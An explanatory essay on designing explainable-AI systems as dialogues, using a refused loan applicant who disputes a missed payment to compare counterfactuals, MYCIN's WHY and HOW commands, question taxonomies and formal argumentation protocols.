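# Explaining AI Decisions Through Dialogue and Argument

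## Why one fixed explanation is often not enough

Explainable AI is the study of how to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. Typically, the system reaches a decision, a method computes a fixed explanation of it, and the user reads the explanation. Another line of work treats explanation as a dialogue, in which the user can ask questions, dispute a reason and find out whether the decision still holds. The user may be someone the decision affects, such as a loan applicant, or a professional, such as a doctor, who must decide whether to follow the system's advice.

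A hypothetical loan application shows where the two approaches differ. The lender uses a scorecard, a simple model that adds and subtracts points for facts about the applicant. Each applicant starts with 40 points and needs 30 to pass.

| Entry | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 40 | 40 |
| Income | +12 | 52 |
| Six years as a customer | +5 | 57 |
| Eight months in the job | −9 | 48 |
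| Debt | −11 | 37 |
| A missed payment | −15 | 22 |

The total is 22, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant does not dispute her income, her debts or her time in the job, but she says the missed payment is not hers. If she is right and the lender removes that entry, her score rises to 37 and she passes.

One common kind of fixed explanation is a feature attribution, a list of how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. A scorecard's points column is already such a list. It would show the applicant that the missed payment lowered her score more than anything else, which is useful to know. But the minus 15 records only how the model treated the entry, and it would be the same if the entry were false, so the list doesn't address her objection that the entry is wrong.

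The other common kind is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Twelve months in the job would remove the minus 9 and bring the score to 31, a pass. The lender might write, "Had you been in your job for twelve months, we would have approved the loan." *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* lists several of the usual standards for a good counterfactual: the change should really lead to the other outcome, be small, involve few inputs, and be feasible. Waiting four more months meets all of these.

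It is also useless to her. Removing the missed payment would reverse the decision too, but a program that looks for feasible changes would probably leave that out, since nobody can go back and pay an old bill on time. Even if the program included it, the explanation "Had you not missed a payment, you would have passed" would still assume that she missed one. She wants contestation (having a mistaken decision reviewed), but she would be getting advice on recourse (changing her circumstances to obtain a different decision).

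The attribution does identify the entry she disputes, and a lender could fairly argue that a complaints form could handle the dispute from there. This nearly works with a scorecard, because she can subtract the entry's points herself. With most machine-learning models she cannot, so she would file her complaint without knowing whether winning it would change the decision. For many other applicants, the fixed explanation is enough. Someone who accepts every entry and wants to know when to reapply needs only the sentence about twelve months.

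### Explaining and arguing

The applicant lacks an argument. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, separate explanation from argument by purpose. People explain to help someone understand, and they argue to convince. The practical test is whether the matter at issue is in doubt. Their example of an explanation, taken from a logic textbook, is that the space shuttle Challenger blew up shortly after launch because an O-ring seal in a booster had failed. Nobody doubts that the shuttle exploded, and the failed seal explains why. Their example of an argument is a conversation in a bank. A manager asks a customer, Smith, for a credit reference, and Smith answers that his friend Jones will vouch for him. The manager doubts Smith's trustworthiness, and Jones's word is supposed to establish it.

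The manager then asks how he can know that Jones is trustworthy, and Smith assures him that Jones is. Each man's credibility now depends on the other's. Bex and Walton's remedy is a third party who can vouch for Jones and whose own credibility depends on neither man. The loan applicant can run into the same circular reasoning. Suppose she asks how the lender knows that she missed a payment, and the answer is that her file lists one. That reply uses the disputed entry as proof of itself. She needs evidence from outside the file, such as a record from the company that should have received the money.

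The same sentence can be an explanation or an argument, depending on what the hearer already believes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) gives an example from the researchers Antaki and Leudar: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This is an explanation for a hearer who already knows that the water is hot, but for one who doubts it, it is an argument that the water should be hot.

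Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "We refused the loan because you missed a payment." The applicant accepts that the lender refused her but disputes that she missed a payment, so the lender now has to argue for that claim. This seems to be an ordinary part of explaining rather than a sign that the conversation has broken down. According to Miller, Antaki and Leudar found that most of the statements people make while explaining support claims, such as the claim that the cause really occurred. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which derives its model of explanation dialogues from data, also reports that argumentation is frequent in these dialogues.

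Argumentation theory is the study of such exchanges. It grew out of logic, dialectic and rhetoric, and it covers how premises support or undermine a conclusion and how people can settle, or at least manage, a disagreement by giving reasons. This includes both the structure of a single argument and the conduct of the whole exchange, such as who bears the burden of proof. Computational argumentation expresses these ideas in a form that a program can process.

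The applicant who asks "Why?" might want an argument for the decision or an explanation of it. Bex and Walton point out that in the formal dialogue systems descending from Hamblin's early work, the question can only request an argument. The first AI programs to answer "Why?" did nearly the opposite, treating it as a request for an explanation.

### From MYCIN to Miller's review

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules taken from human experts. Stanford researchers developed it in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, and it asked the physician questions as it worked through a case. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project. By 1973 Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule behind the current question. The group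 realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Shortliffe's colleague Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which a physician questions MYCIN using the commands WHY and HOW. MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program lists what it has already established about the organism (its gram stain, its shape, its use of oxygen) and displays the rule it is trying: if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the larger goal of identifying the organism, while HOW moves down. When the physician asks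 how MYCIN established the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the physician entered it.

That curt reply is close to what the loan applicant needs, because it traces a fact to whoever supplied it. A lender's system with a HOW command would have to identify who reported the missed payment. Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at M.I.T., had asked for this ability in 1973. He wanted a program to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct them.

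MYCIN still could not hold a conversation. Its builders admit that it had "no sense of dialogue", so each question had to stand alone, without reference to anything earlier. During a consultation, physicians could use WHY to ask "why do you need to know this?" but not "why should I believe you?" The rules also left out the medical reasons behind them, so MYCIN had little to offer a physician who doubted a rule itself. When the same group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a consultation program.

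Miller describes EDGE, a system Alison Cawsey developed in the early 1990s to explain complex principles through dialogue in ordinary language. EDGE planned its explanation piece by piece as the dialogue went on, and opened a sub-dialogue when the user interrupted. It also kept an estimate of what the user already knew, which it updated by asking directly or by drawing inferences from requests for clarification. But EDGE was a teaching system and did not have to explain decisions of its own, so users had none to contest. Miller also calls its evaluation anecdotal.

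Miller's review, published in a journal in 2019, drew attention back to this older tradition. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications because he worried that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He concluded that the explanations people give each other are contrastive, selected and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" might mean "instead of approving me" or "when you approved my sister". *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits this finding with inspiring many researchers to work on counterfactual explanations.

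People explain an event by selecting one or two causes out of a great many, and some evidence suggests that adding extra information does harm. Tetlock and Boettger told some participants that a student named David studied 3 hours a week and told others that he studied 31, then asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both groups. Giving a full list of point scores to someone who doubts a single entry may well obscure what she cares about in the same way. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were not reading a model's output.

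People shape an explanation to fit what they think the listener knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain to a partner why he had done it. Some heard that the partner already knew about George himself, others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight, and others that the partner knew neither. The participants chose causes they believed the partner didn't know. A lender that sends every refused applicant the same form of explanation cannot adapt it to what each applicant knows.

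All of this evidence is about people explaining things to other people. It is a reasonable guide to what users will expect from a machine, but it doesn't show whether meeting those expectations helps them judge the machine's decisions better. Miller also observed that recent work on explaining machine-learning models had not yet taken up the interactive side of his findings. He raised but left open the question of what a system should do when the user does not accept the explanation it has selected.

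### Letting the user steer

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes feature attributions and counterfactuals as "static" explanations, which give users little opportunity to disagree with the role of an input or with the output itself. It proposes an exchange in which the machine and the user both contribute reasons, each attacking or supporting something already said. In the paper's example, the machine gives a reason for recommending a film. The user can attack the recommendation or the reason, and the machine can add another reason to support the first.

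In the loan example, the applicant decides which part of the case gets examined. She disputes the missed payment but not her debts or her eight months in the job. The lender's system must then support that entry or stop relying on it. Another applicant with the same score who thought eight months in a job was long enough would be given quite different reasons. So far this is more a design than a demonstrated benefit. Rago and colleagues tested it in simulation, with programs in both roles, and they assume that someone can already represent the user's reasoning as arguments with numerical strengths.

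Users also need to be able to challenge the data behind a decision, which the ability to chat does not guarantee. In the sample dialogue in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, a program classifies a beer as a Blanche. The user asks why, what bitterness means, and why the beer is not a Porter, then says she is unsatisfied. The program responds with another explanation. She chooses the topics throughout, but none of her moves disputes the data, such as the beer's pale colour. An applicant in a dialogue like this could get several explanations of her refusal without ever being able to say that the payment was someone else's.

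A system that argues skilfully may also talk a user out of a correct objection. MYCIN's builders counted persuasion among the purposes of explanation, but the aim has to be warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's actual trustworthiness for the task.

The system first has to work out what the user is asking. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that simple questions to MYCIN could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available and what had come up earlier. "Why did you refuse me?" is also ambiguous. The applicant might want to know which entry led to the refusal, how to get approved next time, or why the lender is so sure that the payment was hers.

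## Finding out what the user wants to know or dispute

People usually ask "Why?" because they have to do something next. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know. One who worked on a supply-chain tool said its users need to know why the system predicts a late delivery, because the reason determines how they respond. They can't do anything about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

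So the first step in designing a dialogue is to find out what the user intends to do with the answer. The loan example has four main possibilities.

| Aim | What the user might ask | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the decision | "Which entries counted against me?" | Debt, a short time in the job and a missed payment cost her 35 points, and the missed payment cost the most |
| Change the outcome | "What would get me approved?" | Twelve months in the job would bring her score to 31 |
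| Have an error corrected | "How do you know the missed payment was mine?" | Who reported it, on what evidence, and that she passes with 37 points without it |
| Decide whether to follow the advice | A loan officer asks, "Should I refuse her?" | The refusal depends on one entry, which she disputes |

Understanding is an aim in itself, but it also serves the other aims. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, call it a necessary foundation for contesting a system, improving it and trusting it appropriately. How much understanding someone needs depends on the aim. For example, an applicant can dispute one entry without knowing how much her income counted in the decision.

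Designers can easily overlook the user who wants an error corrected. *Argumentation Theoretical Frameworks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demollin, Shaheen and colleagues, 2020) also uses the example of a refused loan. It says the system should identify the variable responsible, such as salary or outstanding debt, and tell the applicant what she needs to be eligible. It does not discuss an applicant whose recorded debt belongs to another person.

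Professionals who have to act on a system's advice can also lack the explanation they need. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a doctoral thesis on explanatory dialogue, describes a tool that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020. The tool predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends a kind of support. Caseworkers see ten factors that influenced the recommendation but not how each one affected it, and one caseworker said that you sometimes can't understand what "tilts the scale". A caseworker who knows that one of the ten facts is out of date can't tell whether correcting it would change the recommendation.

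### Sorting the questions

To prepare for their interviews, Liao and colleagues listed questions that existing explanation methods could answer, which they call a question bank. It has nine categories. Three cover the model's training data, output and performance, and a fourth, "how", covers its overall logic. The other five concern a single case: "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this".

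If the applicant wants to be approved next time, she can ask "How to be that", which is a request for a counterfactual explanation. She can also ask "How to still be this" to learn how much could change without changing the result. She has 22 points and needs 30, so any improvement worth fewer than eight points would leave her refused. She would want to know that before spending months on such an improvement. A loan officer could use the same answer to see how close she is to approval.

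"What if" questions can serve two different aims. An applicant who asks "What if I stay in my job for four more months?" is asking about recourse. One who asks "What if the missed payment came off my file?" is deciding whether a complaint is worth making. The system answers both by changing an entry and scoring the application again, but the first answer should lead to a date for reapplying and the second to an investigation of the entry.

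None of the nine categories fits "How do you know that payment was mine?" The questions about input concern the training data, not the facts on file about one person. This gap probably exists because Liao and colleagues built the list from what explanation methods could already do, and no such method can check whether a bill was unpaid. Yet their interviews show that users do want to correct a system. One practitioner wanted users to see why the system thought a project had reached a certain point and to be able to reply, "no, I need you to just understand that we're in Phase 2". Designers using the question bank for a system that people may contest should add a category for whether a fact is right and who supplied it.

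The practitioners recalled 170 questions from users, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. The rest included requests to explain a term, follow-up questions about why the system used a certain feature, and questions about other people's experience with the system. Practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" as the most important questions to answer. They mentioned only three questions of the "what if" or "how to be" kind, but users may still be interested in these, because few commercial products offered such answers and people may not ask for something they have never seen. The numbers are also second-hand, since Liao and colleagues spoke to designers at one company and not to users.

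"Why" is a popular question, but designers learn less from it about what the user wants than from any other. The practitioners said that it tends to come after a surprise and to mean "why not what I expected?" One of them had tried LIME, a widely used program for producing feature attributions, on a tool that predicted clothing sales. LIME could show her that a garment wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but her "why" was a "what if" question, since she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Similarly, a loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" can have any of the aims in the table.

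### What kind of conversation it is

A system can often tell what the user wants from what she already accepts, but not from the wording of her question alone. Douglas Walton, who with a co-author drew the distinction between explanation and argument described earlier, classified dialogues by their starting situation and the parties' shared goal. He set out the basic types with Erik Krabbe in 1995 and modelled clarification and explanatory dialogues in later work.

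| Dialogue | Starting situation | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information that the other has | Pass the information on |
| Persuasion | The parties disagree about a claim | Settle the disagreement by argument |
| Inquiry | Nobody has established whether a claim is true | Prove or disprove it |
| Clarification | The hearer finds something the speaker said obscure | Make its meaning clear |
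| Explanatory | One party is puzzled by something and the other understands it | Transfer that understanding |

Walton and Krabbe also recognised negotiation, in which the parties' interests conflict and they want a deal, and deliberation, in which they have to choose what to do.

An applicant who asks which entries lowered her score is seeking information. When she says that the missed payment isn't hers, she starts a disagreement. The lender may never have checked the entry, and then it doesn't know whose payment it was either. In that case, an inquiry to find out would suit both sides better than a persuasion dialogue in which the lender defends its file.

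Questions are easy to misclassify. Demollin and colleagues imagine a system that recommends whether to grant parole based on age and past violations. The user asks, "Is it because of my ethnicity?" Ethnicity isn't among the inputs, so the system looks for a correlation between ethnicity and the data it does use, and reports what it finds. They class this exchange as information-seeking. The search is a good idea, since a bare "no" would be true but could still hide a bias. But someone who asks this about their own parole is probably making an accusation, and if the system finds a correlation, they will want more than a report of it.

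Walton's explanatory dialogue seems to be the type of dialogue best suited to explainable AI. *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) summarises how it works. The user meets an anomaly, something she didn't expect, and assumes that the explainer understands it. The two agree on their roles and on some propositions that both already understand. The explainer then answers her request for an explanation, and she accepts the answer or asks for more, which can temporarily turn the conversation into an argument. The dialogue succeeds if the user gains the understanding that the explainer had at the start.

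This depends on the explainer having it, and the lender's system has no understanding of whose payment it was.

### The doctor who asks about leukaemia

Bodlović and colleagues argue that a doctor who questions a diagnostic system typically wants a justification, meaning good reasons to accept the diagnosis. They therefore consider explanatory dialogue the wrong model for this exchange. They base their example on an exam case about a 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy who comes to the emergency department with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough.

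The doctor first asks why the patient has these symptoms. The system answers that she has autoimmune haemolytic anaemia associated with a respiratory infection. In this type of anaemia, the immune system destroys red blood cells. So far the exchange is an explanation, since nobody doubts that she has the symptoms.

The doctor's second question is "Why anaemia?", and she adds that acute leukaemia would also explain dark urine, fever and a cough. She is now asking why she should believe the diagnosis, rather than why the patient is ill. The system replies that anaemia is the best explanation of the symptoms. She asks what makes it better than leukaemia. The system answers that anaemia explains all the findings, while leukaemia explains neither the absence of blasts (immature blood cells) from the patient's blood nor the presence of panagglutinin, an antibody that clumps red cells.

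At first the diagnosis explained the symptoms, but now the symptoms support the diagnosis. The doctor asked "why" every time, so a system can't detect this change from that word alone, but it can from the rival diagnosis she proposed.

Bodlović and colleagues argue that the doctor isn't seeking understanding. On the account they adopt, someone who understands why a patient has a disease can reason correctly about similar cases where some facts differ. The doctor has little use for much of this ability. If the patient was never a drug addict, it doesn't matter whether the diagnosis would change if she had been. They add that a person can gain understanding from something false. Physicists gain understanding from Newton's theory of gravity although the attractive forces it describes do not exist. A wrong diagnosis could likewise give the doctor a sense of how the symptoms fit together, but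 the doctor needs the correct diagnosis.

One could object that a doctor who understands nothing can't judge a justification. The point about blasts persuades her only if she knows what a leukaemia patient's blood would look like, and this kind of reasoning about altered cases counts as understanding. Bodlović and colleagues concede this but argue that such understanding remains secondary. It is welcome when it helps her select the right diagnosis, but she doesn't hold the conversation to acquire it.

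This seems right about her knowledge of medicine, but less so about her knowledge of the system. Bodlović and colleagues themselves note that when the system's diagnosis conflicts with the doctor's, she can't tell which one to reject until she knows whether the system took her evidence into account. She has to learn that from the conversation, and the argument about blasts doesn't include it. The same argument could appear in any haematology textbook, regardless of what led the system to diagnose anaemia.

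An argument can support a decision without explaining why it was made. In Berman's example, a social insurance agency rejects a man's claim for sickness benefit on the stated ground that he could do other work. That may be a good argument for the decision, but the real reason is that the caseworker suspects him of faking because he lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of fraud. A doctor who can check a system's medical argument herself might not mind if it doesn't explain the system's decision about a single patient, but she should mind if she means to rely on the system for the next one.

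A doctor should care whether a diagnostic system would be right for other sets of symptoms, because she doesn't know that it is right about her patient. If it would be wrong in every other case, its output gives her no reason to believe the diagnosis, and she can rely only on the medical argument. Bodlović and colleagues take this too lightly. They imagine a system that is right about this patient but would be wrong for any other set of symptoms, and suggest that the doctor might not care, since she is treating only this patient.

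Even so, their main claim holds for someone deciding whether to follow advice, and also for someone contesting a decision. The loan applicant could understand the scorecard perfectly and still have been refused because of another person's bill. The claim doesn't hold for the applicant who wants to be approved next time. She needs to know how different facts would change the decision, so she most needs answers to the hypothetical questions that don't help the doctor.

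The practical difference for a designer is when to end the dialogue. An explanatory dialogue is over once the user understands, but the doctor's continues until she has good enough reason to accept or reject the diagnosis. A system that checks only whether she understands will stop too soon.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

If the doctor mainly wants to weigh one diagnosis against another, perhaps the system shouldn't begin by recommending one. Tim Miller, who wrote the review of social science research described earlier, proposed this in 2023 under the name evaluative AI. The user states the hypotheses she is considering, and the system gives her the evidence for and against each instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. The doctor would name anaemia and leukaemia at the start and learn that the missing blasts count against leukaemia.

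Some comments that practitioners made to Liao and colleagues support the idea. One who worked on a clinical tool said that when a system explains its own rationale, the message to doctors is essentially "this is how I do it, take it or leave it", and that doctors dislike this. They know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around the choice. The same practitioner thought that users worried about their own biases might want to see both positive and negative evidence. Also, when a doctor has to supply the hypotheses, the system gives her no answer that she could accept without thinking.

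The most serious objection is that the doctor gets evidence only about possibilities that have occurred to her. If the patient has a rare disease that she never considers, a plain recommendation might have brought it to her attention. When the system is more accurate than she is, withholding its conclusion could also make her decisions worse. Weighing evidence also takes time, and another of Liao's practitioners reported that doctors cared most about an unbroken workflow. A designer could partly address these objections by letting the system suggest its own hypotheses, or give its conclusion only when the doctor asks, though either would bring back some of the influence of a recommendation. Whether people decide better with evidence alone is an empirical question, and at least one experiment, discussed later with the other user studies, has tried such an interface.

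Evaluative AI is less useful to someone whose case has already been decided. The refused applicant isn't choosing between hypotheses about her creditworthiness. But she is disputing whether the missed payment was hers or someone else's, and a system that set out the evidence for both possibilities would help her more than one that only gave reasons to believe the file.

### How people ask for reasons and give them

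All of this assumes that users will reveal what they want. Berman studied how people do so when they talk to each other. He collected 12 medical dialogues, most of them between doctors and patients or between anaesthetists in an operating theatre, and found that people rarely asked for an explanation outright. The speaker usually gave a reason along with the claim. For example, when suggesting a new antidepressant, one doctor added that the patient had taken the old one for over two months, at an increased dose, without any effect. The sample is small and Berman didn't choose it at random, but he found the Norwegian dialogues by searching for the word "why", which should have made explicit requests look more common than they are.

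When people did give reasons, the reasons were usually incomplete. Berman uses two terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A datum is a particular fact that supports a claim, and a warrant is the general rule that connects the fact to the claim. People tend to give one and leave the listener to fill in the other. In one consultation, a doctor proposes an X-ray of the patient's lungs. The patient asks why, and the doctor says that her blood oxygen level is a bit low. She asks how high it is, and the doctor says it is 93 percent, when one would expect at least 95. Then she asks what a low level could be a sign of, and whether it means that her lung function is poor. She has asked for a fact, the exact figure, and the rule that makes the fact matter, and a doctor giving a single long explanation would have had to guess that she wanted all three.

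The distinction also helps to identify what someone is disputing. Two anaesthetists disagree about whether to pass a breathing tube through a patient's mouth or his nose. The senior one says that going through the mouth requires more sedation. The junior one replies that he has used that route many times and that it requires none. He is disputing the warrant, not the facts about this patient. The loan applicant who says that the payment wasn't hers is disputing a datum. If she said instead that one missed payment in six years shouldn't take 15 points off anyone's score, she would be disputing a warrant, and checking the file wouldn't answer her objection.

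For a second study, Berman had 74 people rate short pieces of music, and a statistical model estimated their personalities from the ratings. He then paired them up to chat. One person in each pair could see the model's results for the other, along with the musical preferences behind them, and had to explain the results. Only 9 of the 35 conversations discussed what the results were based on. Others were about what words such as "openness" meant, or whether the participant agreed with the result. Some requests for reasons weren't phrased as questions. For example, one participant remarked that the model must take many other people's statistics into account, and the partner rightly took this as a request for confirmation.

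Partners also misread some remarks. One participant wrote that it was hard to see what in the music had led the model to a score of 0 for extraversion. The partner, who had just asked whether the participant agreed with the results, replied, "Yeah, so disagree?" Berman thinks a system should treat such a remark as a request for an explanation. Another participant asked why the model had given such a low score for openness and added, "kind of disagree with that". An explanation would answer the question but would not address the disagreement.

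### Identifying the aim and noticing when it changes

These findings suggest a procedure, although it is a proposal and not a tested method.

1. Before building anything, collect questions from real users and find out what each person would do with the answer. Liao and colleagues suggest having users sort cards that carry the types of question. Include a card for disputing a fact and another for disputing a rule.
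2. Answer the first "Why?" briefly, with the fact that mattered most and where it came from, and ask whether the fact is right. This separates the user who wants an error corrected from the others at once.
3. If she accepts the facts, ask what she wants to do next. An applicant may want to know how to be approved. A professional may have another conclusion in mind, and the system should invite her to name it.
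4. Watch for signs that the aim has changed. "How do you know?", a rival conclusion or a counterexample usually means that the user wants an argument. A question about next month or next year suggests that she wants to change the outcome. If she asks about a word, explain the word, and if she says that she doesn't understand, don't take it for disagreement.
5. When the aim seems to have changed, check this with the user, and keep the earlier question open until she has settled it or dropped it.

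Suppose the loan applicant asks why the lender refused her. The system answers that the largest deduction was for a missed payment, names the company that reported it, and asks whether the entry is right. She says it isn't and asks what would happen if it came off her file. The system tells her that she would pass with 37 points. Because she has just disputed the entry, the system should offer to have it checked rather than recommend that she pay her bills on time. Without the dispute, the same question could be a request for advice.

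Then she asks how long she would have to wait if the lender rejected her complaint. Now she does want advice, and the answer is four months. She hasn't given up the dispute or admitted to missing the payment, but a poorly designed system would treat her question as if she had. To avoid this mistake, the system needs a record of what she has and hasn't conceded, which a formal dialogue protocol provides.

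## Setting the moves and questions of the dialogue

A dialogue protocol is the set of rules that determines which moves each party may make, when they may make them, and how the exchange ends. It includes a commitment store, which records what each party has asserted or conceded and must defend or withdraw. This record stops a system from treating an applicant's question as an admission. According to *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010), the philosopher Charles Hamblin and others proposed the first formal dialogue systems for argumentation in the 1970s.

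| Part of a protocol | What it settles | In the loan dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | What a party can do in a turn | The applicant can ask for a reason, deny a claim or accept it |
| Turn order | Who moves next, and what they have to respond to | After a denial, the system must deal with it before raising anything else |
| Commitment stores | Which claims each party has to stand by | The system has claimed that she missed a payment |
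| Burden of proof | Who has to support a disputed claim | The lender relies on the missed payment, so the lender supports it |
| Closing conditions | When the dialogue may end, and with what result | It can't end as settled while her denial has no answer |

Protocols often define a move by what must be true before a party makes it and what becomes true afterwards. In *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2025) let a party deny a claim only if the other party has committed to it. The denial then goes into the denier's own commitment store. Asking about a claim adds nothing to the asker's store, but the other party must answer or admit that it doesn't know.

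An applicant who asks "How do you know I missed a payment?" takes on no commitment, but if she says "I did not miss a payment", she commits herself to that claim, and the system could ask her to support it. A designer should offer both moves, because many people will doubt an entry on their file without being able to prove it false.

Castagna and colleagues follow Hamblin in treating commitments as public statements, which need not match what a party believes. This suits a machine, because the lender's system can be required to defend a claim it has made without anyone having to decide whether a scorecard has beliefs.

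### Explaining, arguing and checking the result

Bex and Walton proposed a dialogue system that combines explanation and argument, using the context of the conversation to tell them apart. Commitment stores would give a program a simple way to do this. It would treat "why?" as a request for an explanation if the claim is in both parties' stores, and as a request for an argument if only the system has committed to it.

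In their system, the user asks for an explanation, the explainer attempts one, and the user can probe it. The conversation can then shift to an examination, a separate dialogue that tests whether the explanation succeeded. In the loan case, the system might ask the applicant what would have to change for her to pass. If she said that both the missed payment and her short time in the job would have to change, her answer would show that she had misunderstood, because either change alone is enough. In *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, Arioua and Croitoru formalized a related system of Walton's and gave it a more general protocol.

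An examination is useful because people often say they understand when they don't. But it's a poor test for an applicant who disputes the decision, because understanding the scorecard doesn't settle whose bill it was. Castagna and colleagues describe the examination as the user's way of evaluating the explanation, which would serve her better because she would ask the questions.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) did not find a separate examination stage when they studied real conversations. For *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, question sessions on Reddit, chatbot transcripts and US Supreme Court hearings. They labelled each piece of text as, for example, a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument, then worked out which pieces tend to follow which. The court hearings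 supplied 145 of the dialogues, more than any other type, so their model may make explanation look more argumentative than it is in ordinary life.

*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* turned the results into a protocol. Typically, the user asks a question, and the explainer either answers or asks what the user means. The user can then acknowledge the answer, ask a follow-up question or argue. Arguing starts a smaller dialogue within the main one, in which a party can accept the argument, counter it or explain further. The explanation can then resume. The user's acknowledgement replaces Bex and Walton's examination.

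A user who acknowledges an explanation hasn't necessarily accepted it. In the typical sequence that Madumal and colleagues give, the user asks a question, hears the explanation, acknowledges it and only then argues against it. If a lender's system took "OK" as agreement, it would record a concession just before the applicant objected. The protocol doesn't prevent this mistake because it doesn't define commitments. The researchers left them out because they couldn't observe them in the transcripts.

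They tested the protocol with 14 people who played *Ticket to Ride*, an online game about building railway routes. An assistant predicted the opponent's next moves for each player, partly from where the opponent was looking. Players could type anything to the assistant, and a hidden researcher wrote its replies following the protocol, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke its rules because moves overlapped, as when a player started an argument before the previous exchange had finished.

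This is decent evidence that people can talk freely while staying close to such a loose set of rules. The result of 96 out of 101 is weaker than it sounds, though, because one party to every conversation was deliberately following the protocol. The test also checked only the order of the moves. In one exchange, the assistant predicts that the opponent will build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player replies that he is going to El Paso, and the assistant immediately agrees. The exchange would have counted as valid even if the assistant had agreed only to please the player.

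The transcripts also suggest that designers shouldn't wait for users to start an argument. People argued with each other in most of the sources, but the conversations with chatbots contained hardly any argument. A loan applicant may not realise that she can contradict the lender's system unless it tells her.

### A fixed menu of questions

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, the source of the beer example, gives the user a menu instead. Its rules form a dialogue grammar, which generates every permitted conversation, just as a language's grammar generates its sentences. Each conversation consists of a claim by the system, an optional explanation and an ending. The design is for classifiers that follow readable rules, such as decision trees.

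After the system states its classification, the user can ask why it chose that class or why it didn't choose another. She can ask what a feature means, or what range of numbers a word such as "high" covers. She can ask for a different explanation, and she can accept or reject the classification.

The system keeps several lists during the dialogue. Once it has defined bitterness, the user can't ask for that definition again while they are discussing the same explanation. Once it has explained why the beer isn't a stout, stout comes off the list of alternatives she can ask about. The conversation is therefore sure to end, because she eventually runs out of questions. The lists record only what the system has told her and what she may still ask, not what either party has to defend.

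In a study of this design, participants saw the details of a basketball player, a beer or a thyroid patient, along with the system's classification. They questioned the system until they were ready to accept or reject its answer. The researchers collected 60 dialogues, including 37 about beer. Some participants contributed more than one. The average dialogue took 14 moves and about seven minutes. In all but three dialogues, the participant asked for an explanation.

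The system gave 76 counterfactual explanations, and participants asked for an alternative to nearly half of them. The researchers conclude that the explanation a program ranks highest may be far from the one the user finds most relevant. That is plausible, but people may also have asked out of curiosity or confusion. For example, one participant asked why the beer wasn't a pilsner, then asked for an alternative and got another explanation about pilsner. The participant hadn't seen the difference between the two requests and felt that the second answer added nothing. Letting people ask again takes little effort, whatever their reason for asking.

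The study is less informative about disputes, because the classifications in all three cases were correct and a participant who accepted everything without thinking would have been right every time. The researchers gave users no way to dispute the data because they thought premises based on it "can by no means be claimed invalid". This may be reasonable for the colour of a beer, but it isn't for an entry on a credit file. If a user rejects the classification, the dialogue ends with a polite goodbye.

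### Making the system defend its claims

Castagna and colleagues' protocol, Explanation–Question–Response (EQR), gives the user a way to attack the claim itself. The explainer opens by stating an explanation, and the questioner must deny it or ask about it. The two then take turns, and each may make only one move per turn, apart from moves that manage the conversation. Each must first accept, reject or answer the other's last move. The questioner has slightly more freedom and can accept a reply and then raise a different objection.

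In their example, the explainer says that it will rain soon because it's windy and dark clouds are coming. The questioner asks why, since it's sunny. The explainer says they heard it on Channel 717, which the questioner calls very unreliable. The explainer asks whether that's true even for the weather forecast, and the questioner says it's especially true for that. If the explainer accepts this, the explanation has failed.

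The burden of proof lies with the explainer, which has to concede if it can't answer a question. For example, a lender's system would lose the point if it couldn't identify who reported the missed payment. Either party wins if the other concedes and leaves, and the questioner needs to raise only one doubt that the explainer can't answer. If either party rejects the other's last argument before leaving, the result is a draw, which Castagna and colleagues call a rational disagreement.

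Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, also requires whoever makes a claim to defend it on request. The theory describes a critical discussion, an ideal procedure for resolving a disagreement on its merits. The parties first establish that they disagree, then settle their roles and identify what they both accept. They then argue, and finally determine whether the claim has been successfully defended. The theory sets ten rules for their conduct.

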